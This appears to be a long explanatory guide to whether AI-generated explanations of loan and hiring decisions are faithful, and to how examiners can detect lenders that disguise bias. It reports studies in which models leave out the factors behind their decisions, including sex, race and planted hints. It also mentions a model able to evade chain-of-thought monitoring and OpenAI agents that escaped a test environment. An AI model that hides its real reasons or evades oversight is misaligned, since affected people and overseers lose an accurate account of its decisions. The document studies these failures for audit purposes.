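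Many recent models also write a *chain of thought*, a long working-out, before they answer. It can therefore influence the decision, so it is more likely to describe that decision accurately than a justification written afterwards, but applicants rarely see it.

### Faithfulness and how to test it

An explanation is *faithful* if it accurately reflects the factors behind a decision. *A Removal Based Approach to Improve LLM Faithfulness at Test-Time* (2026) distinguishes incomplete explanations, which omit a factor that influenced the answer, from unsound ones, which cite a factor that did not. If the letter mentions only the woman's savings, its explanation is incomplete when her sex also counted against her and unsound when her savings made no difference.

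The basic test for incompleteness is to change one factor in the application and check whether the decision changes and whether the stated reasons mention that factor. Suppose the lender writes two versions of each of 1,000 applications, identical except for the applicant's sex. The model accepts only the man's version in 70 pairs and only the woman's version in 30, and gives both versions the same decision in the other 900. Men have an advantage of (70 − 30)/1,000, or 4 percentage points. If the reasons for the 100 split decisions hardly ever mention sex, they leave out a factor that affected those decisions.

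The subtraction matters because a language model can give different answers to the same question. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) warns against treating a single run as definitive evidence about faithfulness. If the 30 splits in women's favour were due to chance, roughly 30 of the 70 in men's favour probably were too. The test can therefore show that sex affects the lender's decisions, but not which women were refused a loan because of it.

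### Unmentioned influences on loan decisions

Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026), in *Biases in the Blind Spot*, ran this test on seven models that made loan, hiring and university admission decisions. A separate language model read a small sample of applications, proposed factors that might matter, and worked out how to add or remove each one. The researchers counted a factor as unmentioned if the model gave it as a reason in no more than 30% of its responses to the pairs with split decisions. They found these unmentioned influences in up to 2,500 synthetic loan applications:

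| What raised the chance of approval | Models affected | Size of the advantage |
|---|---|---|
| being a woman | five of the seven | 1.5 to 2.8 points |
| good English | Gemma 3 12B, Gemma 3 27B, Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2.1 to 4.8 points |
| a formal style | Gemma 3 12B, Gemma 3 27B | 3.3 to 4.4 points |
| belonging to an ethnic minority, or having a name that suggests it | Claude Sonnet 4, QwQ-32B | 2.0 to 6.0 points |
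| belonging to a minority religion | Claude Sonnet 4 | 3.7 points |

In one pair, the applications differed only by a sentence about the applicant's religion. Claude Sonnet 4 rejected one version and explained that the applicant's debt was too high relative to income. It approved the other and explained that the applicant's creditworthiness outweighed the same debt. Neither response gave religion as a reason. Someone who received the rejection could check the debt figure, find it correct, and have no cause for suspicion.

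Every unmentioned gender effect in the study favoured women, and every unmentioned racial effect favoured minorities, so on average a refused woman would not have lost out because of her sex. An applicant who wrote informally or in poor English might have lost out because of their writing. The direction of bias may also change. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (2026) compared résumés that were identical except for the candidate's name and reports that racial bias reversed between generations of models.

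These advantages are small for any one applicant, but an advantage of 3 percentage points means 3,000 extra approvals per 100,000 applications. Some may be partly spurious, because rewriting an application to change one factor can change others too. A quality check removed 42% of the proposed factors, but a few bad ones may have remained. The method can also miss discrimination. It detected 85% of the cases in which the researchers had instructed a model to discriminate secretly.

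The researchers also counted a factor as mentioned even when the model dismissed it as irrelevant. Grok 4.1 Fast referred to one race-related factor in 67.5% of its ordinary responses, compared with 6% for GPT-4.1. But in loan decisions, Grok described demographic details as irrelevant to underwriting. An applicant who read this would learn that the model had registered her ethnicity, but not whether it had affected the result.

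### Hiring decisions that changed with a name

*Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (Karvonen and Marks, 2025) reported larger effects in an earlier hiring experiment. Models read versions of real résumés that differed only in signals of race or gender, such as the candidate's name, and decided whom to interview. Every prompt included an instruction to avoid bias. This seemed to work in a simple setting, where the differences between groups were less than 2 points for the open models. When the researchers added realistic details, such as Meta's name, location and description of its culture, the differences reached 12 points. They consistently favoured Black candidates over white ones and women over men.

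Karvonen and Marks then checked the written reasons in the conditions where decisions were biased. They searched for keywords and had GPT-4o review the text, and found no mention of race or gender. They also looked at Claude Sonnet 4's chains of thought for 63 résumés on which its decision had changed with the candidate's apparent race or gender, and none acknowledged either factor.

Removing names might not have helped. When the researchers anonymised the résumés and added a line about membership of a college's alumni network, open models favoured candidates from two historically Black institutions over those from two mostly white ones. A rejected candidate might never guess that this line mattered, and she would not have learned it from the models' stated reasons.

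Asking a model for reasons can also change its decision. With Meta's details in the prompt, three commercial models showed racial differences of 6 to 9 points when they answered only yes or no. The differences disappeared when the models had to reason first, and came back when the prompt also limited interviews to the top 10% of candidates. If an employer tests a model without written reasons but then uses it with them, the test results may not apply.

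### Hints that a model uses without mentioning them

Researchers have also tested faithfulness by planting a hint in a multiple-choice question. If the model switches to the answer the hint suggests, the hint probably influenced its choice, and a faithful explanation should mention the hint.

*Why Models Know But Don't Say* (Young, 2026) examined 10,506 answers in which 12 open-weight models, whose files anyone can download, had followed a misleading hint. Some hints attributed the wrong answer to a Stanford professor, and others presented it as coming from a stolen answer key. The chain of thought and the final answer both mentioned the hint in 32% of cases. In 55% only the chain of thought did, and in 12% neither did. GPT-OSS-120B mentioned the hint in 93% of its chains of thought but in none of its 819 final answers.

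People who see only the final text therefore miss much of what they could have learned from the chain of thought. The gap might be smaller for rejection letters. The study counted keywords, which misses paraphrases. Its questions also asked for a choice of one option, so there was little reason to discuss the hint in a short answer, whereas a rejection letter is supposed to give reasons.

*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026), a companion study, used another language model to judge whether the chain of thought acknowledged the hint. The acknowledgment rate ranged from 39.7% to 89.9% across the 12 models. By type of hint, it was lowest (35.5%) when the hint was that the model had supposedly given the same answer before, and highest (79.4%) for the stolen answer key. Larger models did not consistently acknowledge hints more often.

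These rates depend heavily on the method. Young reports that Chen and colleagues at Anthropic found in 2025 that Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hints it used only 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39%. *Lie to Me* puts DeepSeek-R1 at 74.8%, probably because it used more explicit hints and a broader definition of acknowledgement, though the model may also have changed in the meantime. Judging the same responses a second way raised the overall rate from 69.7% to 82.6%. A supplier that advertises a single faithfulness score should therefore have to publish the test behind it.

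This line of research started with Turpin and colleagues in 2023. According to Young, they put misleading cues in the prompt, such as an expert's suggested answer or worked examples in which the position of the correct answer followed a pattern. The cues systematically changed the models' answers, but the explanations did not mention them. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) found unfaithful reasoning on standard test questions without planted cues. Models trained to reason at length were more faithful, but not entirely.

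### When the stated reasons are informative

The reasons a model gives can still be useful. In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) tested whether an explanation helps someone predict what the model will do next. One of 18 models judged a case, such as whether an employee was likely to leave or a patient had heart disease, and explained its answer. A second model then predicted the first one's answer to a similar case that differed in one or two facts, once without the explanation and once with it.

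The score is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivers:

(accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without).

If predictions were right 70% of the time without the explanation and 79% with it, the score would be 0.09/0.30, or 30%. The 18 models scored between 11% and 37%, so each model's explanations contained useful information. But 5% to 15% of explanations were highly misleading, meaning that all five predictor models got the next case wrong after reading them.

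Mayne and colleagues also replaced each explanation with one from an unrelated model that had given the same answer. The models' own explanations scored higher, by 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points depending on the model family. The researchers take this as evidence that models have some privileged knowledge of themselves. They may be right, but the unrelated models' explanations still scored 28% to 33%, which suggests that most of the benefit comes from reasons any competent model could have given.

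These results are compatible with the hiring and loan experiments. If income and debt determine the outcome of nearly every application, an explanation that includes only those two factors will predict most decisions well, even if it omits a 2-point advantage for one sex. That explanation may be good enough for an applicant who wants to know how to qualify next time, but it fails one who suspects sex discrimination, because it leaves out the effect of sex.

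The kind of task matters as well. Karvonen and Marks suggest that a chain of thought is more likely to be faithful when a model needs the steps to reach its answer. In résumé screening, a model can choose easily and then produce a plausible justification. On this view, a step-by-step calculation of whether an applicant can afford the repayments deserves more trust than a paragraph on why she seems a poor risk. The subject may matter too. In the prediction tests, explanations scored 43% on diabetes cases but only 6% on moral dilemmas about which pedestrians a car should hit. In one dilemma, GPT-5.2 let the car continue into four men rather than swerve into women, citing a principle against actively intervening. When the men and women were swapped, it chose to swerve into the men.

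### A model that writes the letter but does not decide

A lender can avoid part of the problem by letting a scorecard or fixed rules make the decision and using a language model only to put the reasons into a letter. This is safer because someone can compare the letter with the scorecard or rules, but the letters still need checking.

*Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives* (2026) had language models turn SHAP attributions into prose. Depending on the dataset, between 3% and 19% of statements by one large model, Mistral Large, were wrong about whether a fact had counted for or against the person. The narratives stated 84% of facts about women correctly when the model did not know people's protected characteristics, and 96% when it did. A lender that withholds an applicant's sex from the letter-writing model to be fair to her might therefore get a less accurate letter.

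A letter can also be accurate and still give bad advice. *Right Reason, Wrong Advice* (Arunkumar, 2026) describes a family that applies for American public housing with more than $100,000 in assets and a home it could live in. Either is enough for a refusal. A small model, Gemma 4 12B, mentioned only the assets, so a family that reduced them and applied again would still be refused because of the home.

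In one set of tests, 20 language models explained refusals made by seven rule systems. Of the explanations that gave one complete, correct reason, 37% would have left the person still refused after fixing everything the explanation cited. When there were several grounds for refusal, the best commercial models gave a workable set of reasons in 92% to 99% of cases, but many models struggled with four or more grounds. Asking for every rule that caused the refusal helped. Since the rules are known, a lender can compute the complete list itself and use the model only to put it into words.

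### What developers let others see

When a language model makes the decision itself, its chain of thought is usually the fullest record of that decision. A lender that runs an open-weight model such as DeepSeek-R1 on its own computers can read and store the whole chain of thought. A company that keeps its model private can return a summary or only the answer. OpenAI showed users a summary when it introduced its first reasoning model in 2024. A summary is also generated text and can omit things the original contained.

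*Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Davies and Bearman, 2026) reports two reasons developers give for withholding the full text of a model's reasoning. Competitors could use it to train their own models, and it sometimes contains dangerous information that the final answer leaves out. Both reasons are understandable for a chatbot with millions of users. They are weaker for a few paragraphs about one woman's loan, although a competitor could still collect many such paragraphs. Some developers share the full reasoning with selected outside evaluators, but applicants still can't read it.

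Access to the chain of thought may also become less useful. Davies and Bearman point to OpenAI's disclosure in September 2026 that the reasoning of GPT-6 Astra was substantially harder to monitor than that of earlier models, and that the model could do many more tasks without writing any reasoning. OpenAI adds that such models could evade its monitoring, though mainly in tests that instructed them to. Models can already screen résumés without reasoning first.

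A lender that wants to compare the faithfulness of models' explanations before buying a model will find little help in what developers publish. Anthropic and OpenAI publish some measurements but use different methods, and Google DeepMind does not report them systematically in its safety reports. According to Davies and Bearman, no leading developer publishes a comprehensive set of faithfulness tests.

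Companies also disclose less about their models in general. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 developers of large general-purpose models on 100 indicators. The average score fell to 40, from 58 in the previous edition, although the researchers had made some indicators stricter. Seven companies submitted their own reports, and the researchers had to compile the other six, including those for Anthropic, DeepSeek and xAI (Stanford CRFM, *A comprehensive assessment of the transparency of foundation model developers*, 2025). Partnership on AI reports in its *2026 Transparency Report on Foundation Model Impacts* (2026) that developers increasingly share information privately. The index does not measure whether a lender's letters are accurate.

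### What reaches the applicant

The refused woman is the last to receive the explanation. The model may write a long chain of thought, the developer may summarize or withhold it, and the lender's staff may then edit the answer into a letter. Each step can remove something. If the model's text mentioned her sex, a careful compliance officer would probably delete that sentence before sending the letter, and she would lose the best evidence she could have had.

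A loan applicant can still check whether the facts in a model's explanation are true. In *Does a model's stated reason for rejecting a candidate do any work?*, Rastogi (2026) asked small open models to choose among candidate answers to quiz questions and to name what a rejected candidate's profile lacked. In about 32% of the specific complaints, the profile did contain the fact that the model said was missing. Stronger models reading loan files may do better, but an applicant who is told that she supplied no proof of employment should check what she sent.

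If the document really was missing, sending it may not change the result. When Rastogi added the missing fact to the profile, one group of three models switched to that candidate more often than when he added an irrelevant sentence. A second group showed no clear difference.

A refused applicant cannot tell from one letter whether a factor it doesn't mention affected her case. Testing for that would take many paired applications, and even then the results would describe the system rather than her case. The lender can run those tests and has a legal reason to do so. If its only evidence is the model's own account, it cannot know whether its letters meet the American or the EU standard for explaining a refusal. It should at least keep the application, the instructions to the model, the exact model version and the unedited response, so that someone else can compare them with the letter.

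Some lenders may offer a chatbot that answers questions about a refusal. If the woman asks whether her sex played a part and the chatbot replies that it did not, that generated answer is no better evidence than the letter unless the lender has tested whether the decision changes when the same application comes from a man.

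## Checking an explanation with limited access to the system

To find out whether sex affects a lender's decisions, someone has to run pairs of applications that differ only in the applicant's sex through the lender's model. A refused applicant can't do this because she has only her own refusal letter. An examiner may have many letters, permission to query the model, or the code and data behind it. This access determines which checks the examiner can run, so a lender that restricts it also limits what the examiner can find.

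### With explanations only

Suppose 60 of the 400 refused applicants find one another through a newspaper and pool their letters. They can look for contradictions, such as very different reasons given to two people in nearly the same circumstances, and they can compare the advice that men and women received. They can't work out acceptance rates, because people who got their loans have little reason to join.

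In *ExpProof*, Yadav, Laufer and colleagues (2025) object that such checks put the whole burden of proof on customers. The checks also require many pairs of decisions and explanations, which no single customer can collect.

Pooling is especially weak against cherry-picking, in which the lender returns an explanation that is not the best one under its own selection rule. To prove cherry-picking, the group needs to find one better explanation that the lender could have given. But if the group knows nothing about the model, the method or the rule, some combination of them could have produced any conceivable explanation. To clear the lender, the group would have to rule out every better alternative among an enormous number of candidates. Hinns and colleagues conclude that detection at this level of access is logically possible but infeasible under almost all realistic conditions.

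The group has a better chance if the lender has said what type of model it uses. Suppose the lender claims to use a linear formula, in which income has one fixed weight. It tells a refused woman on 40,000 euros that she would have got the loan with more than 50,000, and a refused man on 60,000 that he would have got it with 50,000 or less. With a fixed weight, extra income either helps everyone or hurts everyone, so these two explanations can't both have come from the model the lender described. Hinns and colleagues use a similar case to show that a simple model limits which explanations are possible. They add that many banks use simple models out of habit, not because the law requires it, so customers can't count on a lender using one.

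### Comparing a surrogate with real decisions

Pooled cases are more useful when the lender has published a surrogate model, because the group can run them through the published rules. In the running example, the surrogate accepts 100 women whom the real model refused. Its fidelity is 0.90 overall, but 1.00 for men and 0.80 for women.

Shahin Shamsabadi, Yaghini and colleagues, in *Washing The Unwashable* (2022), turn this comparison into a test called FRAUD-Detect. For each group, the examiner calculates how often the surrogate agrees with the model's acceptances and how often it turns the model's refusals into acceptances:

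| | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Real acceptances that the surrogate also accepts | 400 of 400 (100%) | 200 of 200 (100%) |
| Real refusals that the surrogate accepts | 0 of 100 (0%) | 100 of 300 (33%) |

A manipulated surrogate narrows the gap between the groups by making different kinds of mistakes about each, while an unmanipulated one should make roughly the same kinds about both. The test measures this difference with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which adds up *p* × ln(*p*/*q*) over the two rates in the table and their complements. If *p* stands for the men's rates and *q* for the women's, the only term here that isn't zero comes from the refusals the surrogate gets right, 100% for men and 67% for women. The divergence is therefore 1 × ln(1/0.667), or about 0.41. The examiner suspects manipulation if the divergence exceeds a threshold she has set.

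The researchers tried the test with four types of complicated model and two types of surrogate on three datasets. In one case, a decision tree imitated a random forest trained on the COMPAS data about Florida defendants. When they manipulated the tree to show half the gap, the divergence quadrupled. The test needs only the surrogate's outputs and the customers' own data and decisions, so a lender can't block it by keeping its real model secret.

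Honest surrogates complicate the test because they usually understate the gap too. Let *T* be the share of real acceptances that the surrogate accepts, and *F* the share of real refusals that it accepts. If both are the same for men and women, then

gap shown = real gap × (*T* − *F*).

A surrogate with *T* = 95% and *F* = 5% for everyone would show a gap of 40 × 0.90 = 36 points instead of 40, even if nobody had tampered with it. An examiner's threshold for suspecting dishonesty therefore has to allow for some innocent divergence.

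A lender that knows about the test can also build a surrogate to pass it. On the COMPAS data, one model had a gap of 21.4 points between racial groups. With a threshold of 0.2, the researchers could produce a surrogate that showed no gap and escaped detection. With a threshold of 0.1, the smallest gap they could show without being detected was 10.7 points. They describe the test as robust because of such results, but a provider could still hide half of the gap at the lower threshold. Lowering the threshold further would leave less room for hiding but would risk accusing honest providers.

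Anyone with enough data to run this test could also count the lender's real decisions by sex to see how differently it treats the men and women in the group. The test adds evidence about whether the lender misled people, and a regulator might need that evidence before imposing a penalty.

### Checking attributions against real cases

Feature attributions need a different check because they make no decisions to count. In *Evaluating the Ability of Explanations to Disambiguate Models in a Rashomon Set*, Rawal, Delaney and colleagues (2026) propose a measure called AXE, based on the idea that the inputs an explanation marks as important should predict the model's decisions well.

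Suppose a lender secretly decides by sex alone, but its letter to a refused woman gives her account balance as the main reason. The examiner takes real applicants whose decisions are known and picks the five with balances closest to hers. If the lender had decided by balance, it would have refused most of them too. Since it decided by sex, it probably approved some and refused others, so the explanation scores badly. If the examiner matches applicants by sex instead, all five are women, and the lender refused them all.

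AXE resists the altered models that Slack and colleagues used to fool LIME and SHAP, because it uses only real cases, not invented applicants. Rawal and colleagues report that it detected this kind of manipulation every time. They also point out that many older quality measures work by changing an input and observing the output, as LIME and SHAP do, so someone can define such a measure to give either method a perfect score.

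AXE is less decisive when an innocent-looking input is closely related to the one the system actually uses. If the lender accepts all 500 men and no women, working hours would predict 700 of the 1,000 decisions correctly, because most of the men work full-time and most of the women don't. Sex predicts all 1,000, so an examiner who compared the two would notice the difference. An input that was almost a copy of sex would be much harder to distinguish from it. The examiner also needs a set of real decisions that the lender has not doctored.

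### Whether to look at the explanations at all

To check even that a lender's explanations have something to do with its decisions, an examiner must be able to ask the system what it would decide about applicants of her choosing. Bordt and colleagues think that an examiner with this access should stop studying the explanations, because she can look for discrimination directly. She can submit her own set of applicants and calculate the acceptance rates for men and women. The explanations are unlikely to reveal a problem, because the lender has no interest in choosing ones that would.

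An examiner who also has the source code and training data can confirm that the lender ran SHAP properly. She still can't show that SHAP gave the correct reason, because a complicated model has no single correct reason to compare it with. Bordt and colleagues concede that nobody yet knows exactly which legal requirements an examiner can check by querying a system.

Most people who receive explanations can't query the system. The refused woman has neither access nor staff, and telling her to ignore the letter leaves her with nothing. This doesn't refute the advice of Bordt and colleagues, which is meant for examiners, but it limits who can use it. It is also a reason to give more examiners access.

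Explanations can also suggest what to test. A lender's model with 20 inputs has 190 pairs of inputs that might interact, and an examiner with a limited number of queries has to choose which to test first. If the lender's letters to many women mention working hours, she can vary the hours and see whether the model's output changes. She can use the letters as leads this way without relying on them as evidence. Bordt and colleagues could accept most of this, since they acknowledge that an examiner's own tests may resemble explanation methods and insist only that she design and run them herself.

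American lenders must give accurate reasons for refusing an application, so a regulator enforcing that rule has to check the reasons themselves, and can do so with direct tests. If a refusal letter cites a low balance, the examiner can submit the same application with a higher balance. A second refusal wouldn't prove the stated reason false, because the application may have another fault that is enough for refusal on its own.

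### When the lender knows who is asking

Direct testing assumes that the examiner is querying the system that decides real cases. A lender could instead connect her to a better-behaved copy.

Suppose the examiner requires women's acceptance rate to be at least 80% of men's. The lender accepts 40% of women and 80% of men, a ratio of 0.5. When the examiner submits the 1,000 applications, the lender changes its answer to "accept" for 120 of the 300 women it would refuse. This raises women's apparent acceptance rate to 64% and the ratio to 0.8, so the lender passes. *Leveraging Imperfect Sources to Detect Fairwashing in Black-Box Auditing* (Garcia Bourrée, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2023, since revised) proves that an examiner with no other source of information can't detect such a change, however many queries she makes.

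Their solution is to compare the answers with a source that the company doesn't control, such as the decisions that ordinary users see. The two sources don't have to match perfectly. In their experiment, a model trained on census data gave women a favourable result at 24% of the men's rate. The simulated company could pass the 80% test by reversing about 32% of its unfavourable answers about women. The interface for examiners recorded sex, but the one for ordinary users showed only names, so the researchers guessed sex from the ending of the first name and were right 94.2% of the time.

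Wrong guesses produce some mismatches even if the company is honest, so the examiner tests whether there are more mismatches than wrong guesses would explain. With a 5% risk of accusing an honest company, the examiner detected the manipulation 70% of the time using 127 comparisons out of a budget of 750 queries. With about 340 comparisons, the examiner detected it every time, but queries used for comparisons can't also be used to measure the gap itself.

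The examiner must estimate the normal rate of mismatches independently. If the lender supplies that figure, it can state one high enough to hide its own changes, which would make the test worthless.

Lending has a second source of evidence, because every refused customer already has a decision letter. These letters are nearly useless for detecting cherry-picking, but an examiner can submit a customer's exact application and compare the answer with the letter. If the facts and the model version are the same, and the model gives the same answer each time, even one mismatch needs explaining. Garcia Bourrée and colleagues mention that researchers found large discrepancies between TikTok's official data interface and its public one during the 2024 European elections. Either a fault or deception can cause such discrepancies, but nobody would have noticed these without the public interface.

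A lender can also answer every query honestly and change its model afterwards. Verma, Manisha and Gujar (2026), in *Fairness Auditing*, calculate how much worse the demographic parity gap could then become. They assume that the lender must keep its answers the same for the applicants the examiner checked but can change any other decision. To widen the gap, it would accept men it had refused and refuse women it had accepted. In the running example, there are 100 such men and 200 such women, so *N* = 300. If the examiner checks *B* applicants and the larger group has *s* members, the lender can always widen the gap by at least

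(*N* − *B*) / *s*.

If she spends all 100 checks on the 300 people whose decisions the lender might want to change, this is (300 − 100)/500 = 0.40, so the gap could grow from 40 points to 80. A random sample of 100 would include only about 30 of those people, so the gap could grow by about 54 points. Verma and colleagues show that an examiner who also wants her sample to reflect the lender's overall gap has even less freedom to concentrate on those people.

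This is a worst case, because the formula assumes the lender can change any individual decision. In experiments with logistic regression and neural networks, the increases were smaller than the formula allows, and they shrank as the examiner checked more people. Still, an audit that finds no problem describes the model only as it was on the day of the audit. Comparing the audited model with the letters customers receive afterwards seems an easier precaution than trying to check everyone.

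### How much access an examiner needs

Examiners usually ask for more access and companies usually resist, citing trade secrets and privacy. In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) measured how much additional access helps auditors. They trained small neural networks to act as auditors and varied how much of a model's internal workings each auditor could see, how many queries it could make, and how large it was.

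In one task, the auditor had to estimate the demographic parity gap of small models with five inputs. With a reasonably large auditing network, going from 4 queries to 100 reduced the average error by 4 to 10 percentage points. Access to the model's internal calculations reduced it by only 1 to 3 points. The gap is the difference between two averages of the model's outputs, so the auditor can estimate it from the outputs alone.

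An examiner who samples 50 men and 50 women from the lender's very large pool of past applicants would estimate the 40-point gap to within about 18 points at 95% confidence. With 500 of each, the margin falls to about 6 points, which is another reason she should use her bargaining power to get more decisions.

The results were very different when the auditor had to detect false answers. A dishonest developer replied to a query with the model's response to a similar applicant who had received the opposite decision. An auditor that saw only "accept" or "refuse" did no better than chance, whatever its size and however many queries it made. Seeing the underlying score and the model's internal layers helped, especially the layers nearest the output and the input. With all of these, the auditor could pick the false answer out of a pair roughly 69% of the time, averaged over the different budgets.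 That is well short of proof, and an examiner with access to customers' letters might do better by comparing those.

Goyal and colleagues also trained lie detectors for four large language models, which matters if a lender uses such a model to make lending decisions. With the most data and access, the detectors averaged 0.99 on the type of lie they were trained on, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. They scored 0.67 on unfamiliar types. A supplier that advertises a lie detector should have to show which types of lie it was trained on.

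### With the code and the data

An examiner who has the lender's code, data and stated selection rule can rerun the procedure and check whether each customer received the top-ranked explanation. Hinns and colleagues tried this on census data. Their fictional provider generated ten candidate counterfactuals for each person and secretly avoided any that changed sex, marital status or family relationship.

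When the provider claimed to choose the candidate closest to the person, the examiner caught the provider within ten cases, because it often returned explanations that were further away than others on the list. The same ten cases showed no discrepancy when the provider claimed to choose the candidate with the fewest changes. Many candidates tie on the number of changes, so the provider could usually find one that did not mention sex and had just as few. The examiner had to look at 100 cases to find 8 in which the provider had returned a worse explanation than its claimed rule required.

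If 8% of a lender's cases contain a visible discrepancy, a random sample of ten will miss all of them 43% of the time (0.92 to the tenth power). A sample of 36 gives a 95% chance of finding at least one. If a rule produces many ties, the check needs either a larger sample or a rule that produces fewer ties.

The check becomes much weaker if the lender withholds the random seed, the number that fixes the chance elements in a computation. The examiner then can't reproduce the lender's explanations exactly and can only judge whether they look worse than they should. Hinns and colleagues tested this idea with 100 pairs of runs, each averaged over the same 500 people. One run in each pair could change any fact about a person, while the other had to leave sensitive facts alone. The restricted run needed fewer changes in 25 of the 100 pairs, although it would be expected to need more because it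 had fewer options.

This happened because the program stops at the first combination of changes the model accepts, which may not be the best. It swaps one randomly chosen fact for another person's, then two, then three. Excluding some facts can keep it from trying unhelpful changes. Hiding the role of sex can therefore make a lender's explanations score better on the usual measures, and an examiner who looks for poor-quality explanations may suspect the wrong lender.

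Even a perfect rerun can't show how many other procedures the lender tried first. Bordt and colleagues add that few examiners have the people and money to retrain and test a system that a large team built over several years, even when the company hands over everything.

### Fixing the method in advance

Since it is so hard to catch a lender choosing its method after seeing the results, it makes sense to have the lender choose first. Hinns and colleagues recommend complete, reproducible specifications, and pre-declared seeds where a method involves chance. For the lender's counterfactuals, a specification published at the start of the year might fix:

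- the version of the model and of the explanation program
- which facts the program may change, with a separate test for the effect of sex
- the ranking rule, including the scale for each fact and what happens in a tie
- the random seeds, or a rule for combining the results of several
- how many candidates the program examines, since a time limit would give different results on a faster computer.

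If a lender has published "fewest changes" as its rule for ranking explanations, it can't switch to "smallest distance" when a customer's top-ranked explanation mentions her sex. An examiner who reruns the procedure then knows that the lender chose the rule before the case arose.

But the lender could still try twenty specifications on last year's applicants and publish the most flattering one. Hinns and colleagues therefore want regulators and industries to agree on standard specifications, especially in fields such as banking. This would leave each lender with fewer choices to exploit. It could also make a bad rule harder to change, so applicants should have a say in setting the standard.

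### What a cryptographic proof can add

A published specification doesn't guarantee that the lender follows it, and checking normally requires access to the model. Yadav and colleagues designed ExpProof, which uses two cryptographic tools to let a customer check her explanation while the model stays secret.

To make a *commitment*, the lender publishes a string computed from the model's internal numbers. Nobody can work out the model from the string, but the lender can't later pass off a different model as the one it committed to. A *zero-knowledge proof* convinces someone that a calculation is correct without revealing the secret numbers used in it.

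The lender first commits to its model, a secret random number and the settings for LIME, unless it publishes the settings. When a customer asks for an explanation, her software sends another random number. The two numbers together determine which simulated applicants LIME uses, so the lender can't keep rerunning the program until it likes the result. The lender then returns the decision, the explanation and a proof that both came from the committed model and settings. The customer's software checks the proof.

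Such proofs used to be impractically slow. Yadav and colleagues save time by proving that LIME's final formula is the best fit, which is easier than proving every step of the search for it. In tests with neural networks on three standard datasets, producing a proof for ordinary LIME took at most a minute and a half, and checking one took 0.12 seconds.

They also offer a version of LIME for applicants so far from qualifying that small changes to their cases all lead to refusal. It first searches for a nearby case with the opposite result and explains the decision from there.

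The proof shows only that the calculation was done correctly. It doesn't show that the facts in the customer's file are right, that the settings were sensible, that LIME's answer describes the model well, or that the model is fair. A lender could even commit to a model altered to fool LIME, and the proof would still be valid even though the explanation was misleading.

Other proofs address fairness directly. According to *Certified but Private* (2026), FairProof can prove that a small neural network treats similar individuals alike, but the time required grows exponentially with network size. FairZK and OATH use aggregate statistics to prove fairness across a population, which is a weaker guarantee. *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* (2026) describes proofs that a model meets a fairness threshold on a given test dataset. An examiner who receives such a proof should ask who chose the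 dataset and whether the lender knew it beforehand, since a model can do well on familiar cases and badly on real applicants.

Garcia Bourrée and colleagues note that regulation does not currently support zero-knowledge proofs. Few applicants would install software to check one, but a consumer organisation could check it for them and confirm that the lender had published the same commitment to everyone.

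### Negotiated access at AI companies

Outside evaluators of the largest AI models face the same limits, and their terms depend heavily on what the company accepts. Goyal and colleagues describe an investigation in the summer of 2026, after autonomous OpenAI agents escaped a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Three researchers from METR, a non-profit evaluator, spent six days at OpenAI's offices. They could examine only seven questions agreed in advance, could not query the main model involved, and had to let OpenAI remove any non-public information from their report.

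An alternative is embedded evaluation, in which a small number of evaluators get much more access to a company's models. Goyal and colleagues cite Anthropic's September 2026 announcement of a partnership with the consulting firm Accenture on embedded evaluation, and a Reuters report the following month about a fight over what independent reviews make public. They say embedded evaluation has downsides but remains appealing because access to a model can be so important.

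An examiner of a lender would have to settle the same terms, although none of this concerns loan letters. Goyal and colleagues contrast a few embedded evaluators with a larger number of independent ones who have less access. Embedded evaluators may find things that outsiders can't, but they may also come to depend on the company's goodwill. For measuring a gap in acceptance rates, Goyal and colleagues' results favour the larger group, provided it gets enough decisions to work with.

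### A checklist for examiners

1. **Write down the question first.** "Does the lender accept fewer women?", "Does sex change its decisions?" and "Are its letters accurate?" need different evidence.
2. **If you have only letters, pool them.** Compare the reasons and advice given to men and women with similar facts, and check whether the type of model the lender claims to use could have produced them.
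3. **If the lender offers a surrogate, ask for its errors by group.** Count wrong acceptances and wrong refusals separately, and compare the surrogate with real decisions.
4. **If it offers attributions, test them on real applicants.** See whether the inputs it names predict the decisions better than sex does.
5. **If you can query the system, use your own cases.** Include pairs that differ only in sex, and enough men and women to estimate the gap usefully.
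6. **Compare the answers with decisions that customers actually received.** Estimate the normal rate of mismatches yourself, and repeat the comparison after the audit.
7. **If you have the code, rerun a random sample of explanations.** Ten is too few. Ask for the seeds, the ranking rule and the rule for ties.
8. **Ask when the lender adopted its specification.** Request dated records, including any alternatives it tried.
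9. **If the lender offers a cryptographic proof, find out exactly what it proves.** Ask who chose the settings and the test data.
10. **Publish the terms of your access.** List the questions you could not ask, the systems you could not query and anything the lender made you remove.

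## Testing what explanations do to the people who receive them

An explanation can pass all of an examiner's checks and still be useless to the person who gets it. Suppose the lender truthfully tells the refused woman that she would have got the loan with 14,000 dollars in her account, so she starts saving. But the lender's file lists her income as 5,000 dollars a year instead of 50,000, and correcting that would also have got her the loan. The letter doesn't mention income, so she never checks it. Comparing the letter with the model would reveal nothing wrong, so someone has to watch what people do after reading such a letter to discover the problem.

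### Four outcomes to keep apart

Studies of explanations often report that people found them "useful" or "effective", which can refer to at least four different outcomes.

| Outcome | How to measure it | Whom it serves |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction | ask the applicant whether the letter was clear and helpful | mostly the lender, which gets fewer complaints |
| Trust | ask whether she accepts the decision, or whether she would rely on the system | the lender in any case, the applicant only if the system deserves it |
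| Correct understanding | ask her to predict the decision if one fact were different | the applicant, and the lender when its own staff need to catch mistakes |
| Successful action | see whether she finds an error, gets a refusal overturned or later obtains a loan | the applicant, and the lender when the refusal was a mistake |

An explanation can improve a person's satisfaction, trust or understanding while worsening another of the three. A friendly, vague letter from a lender may raise a loan applicant's satisfaction and trust without improving her understanding of the decision. If the letter states a rule that she finds unjust, she may understand the decision better but trust the lender less.

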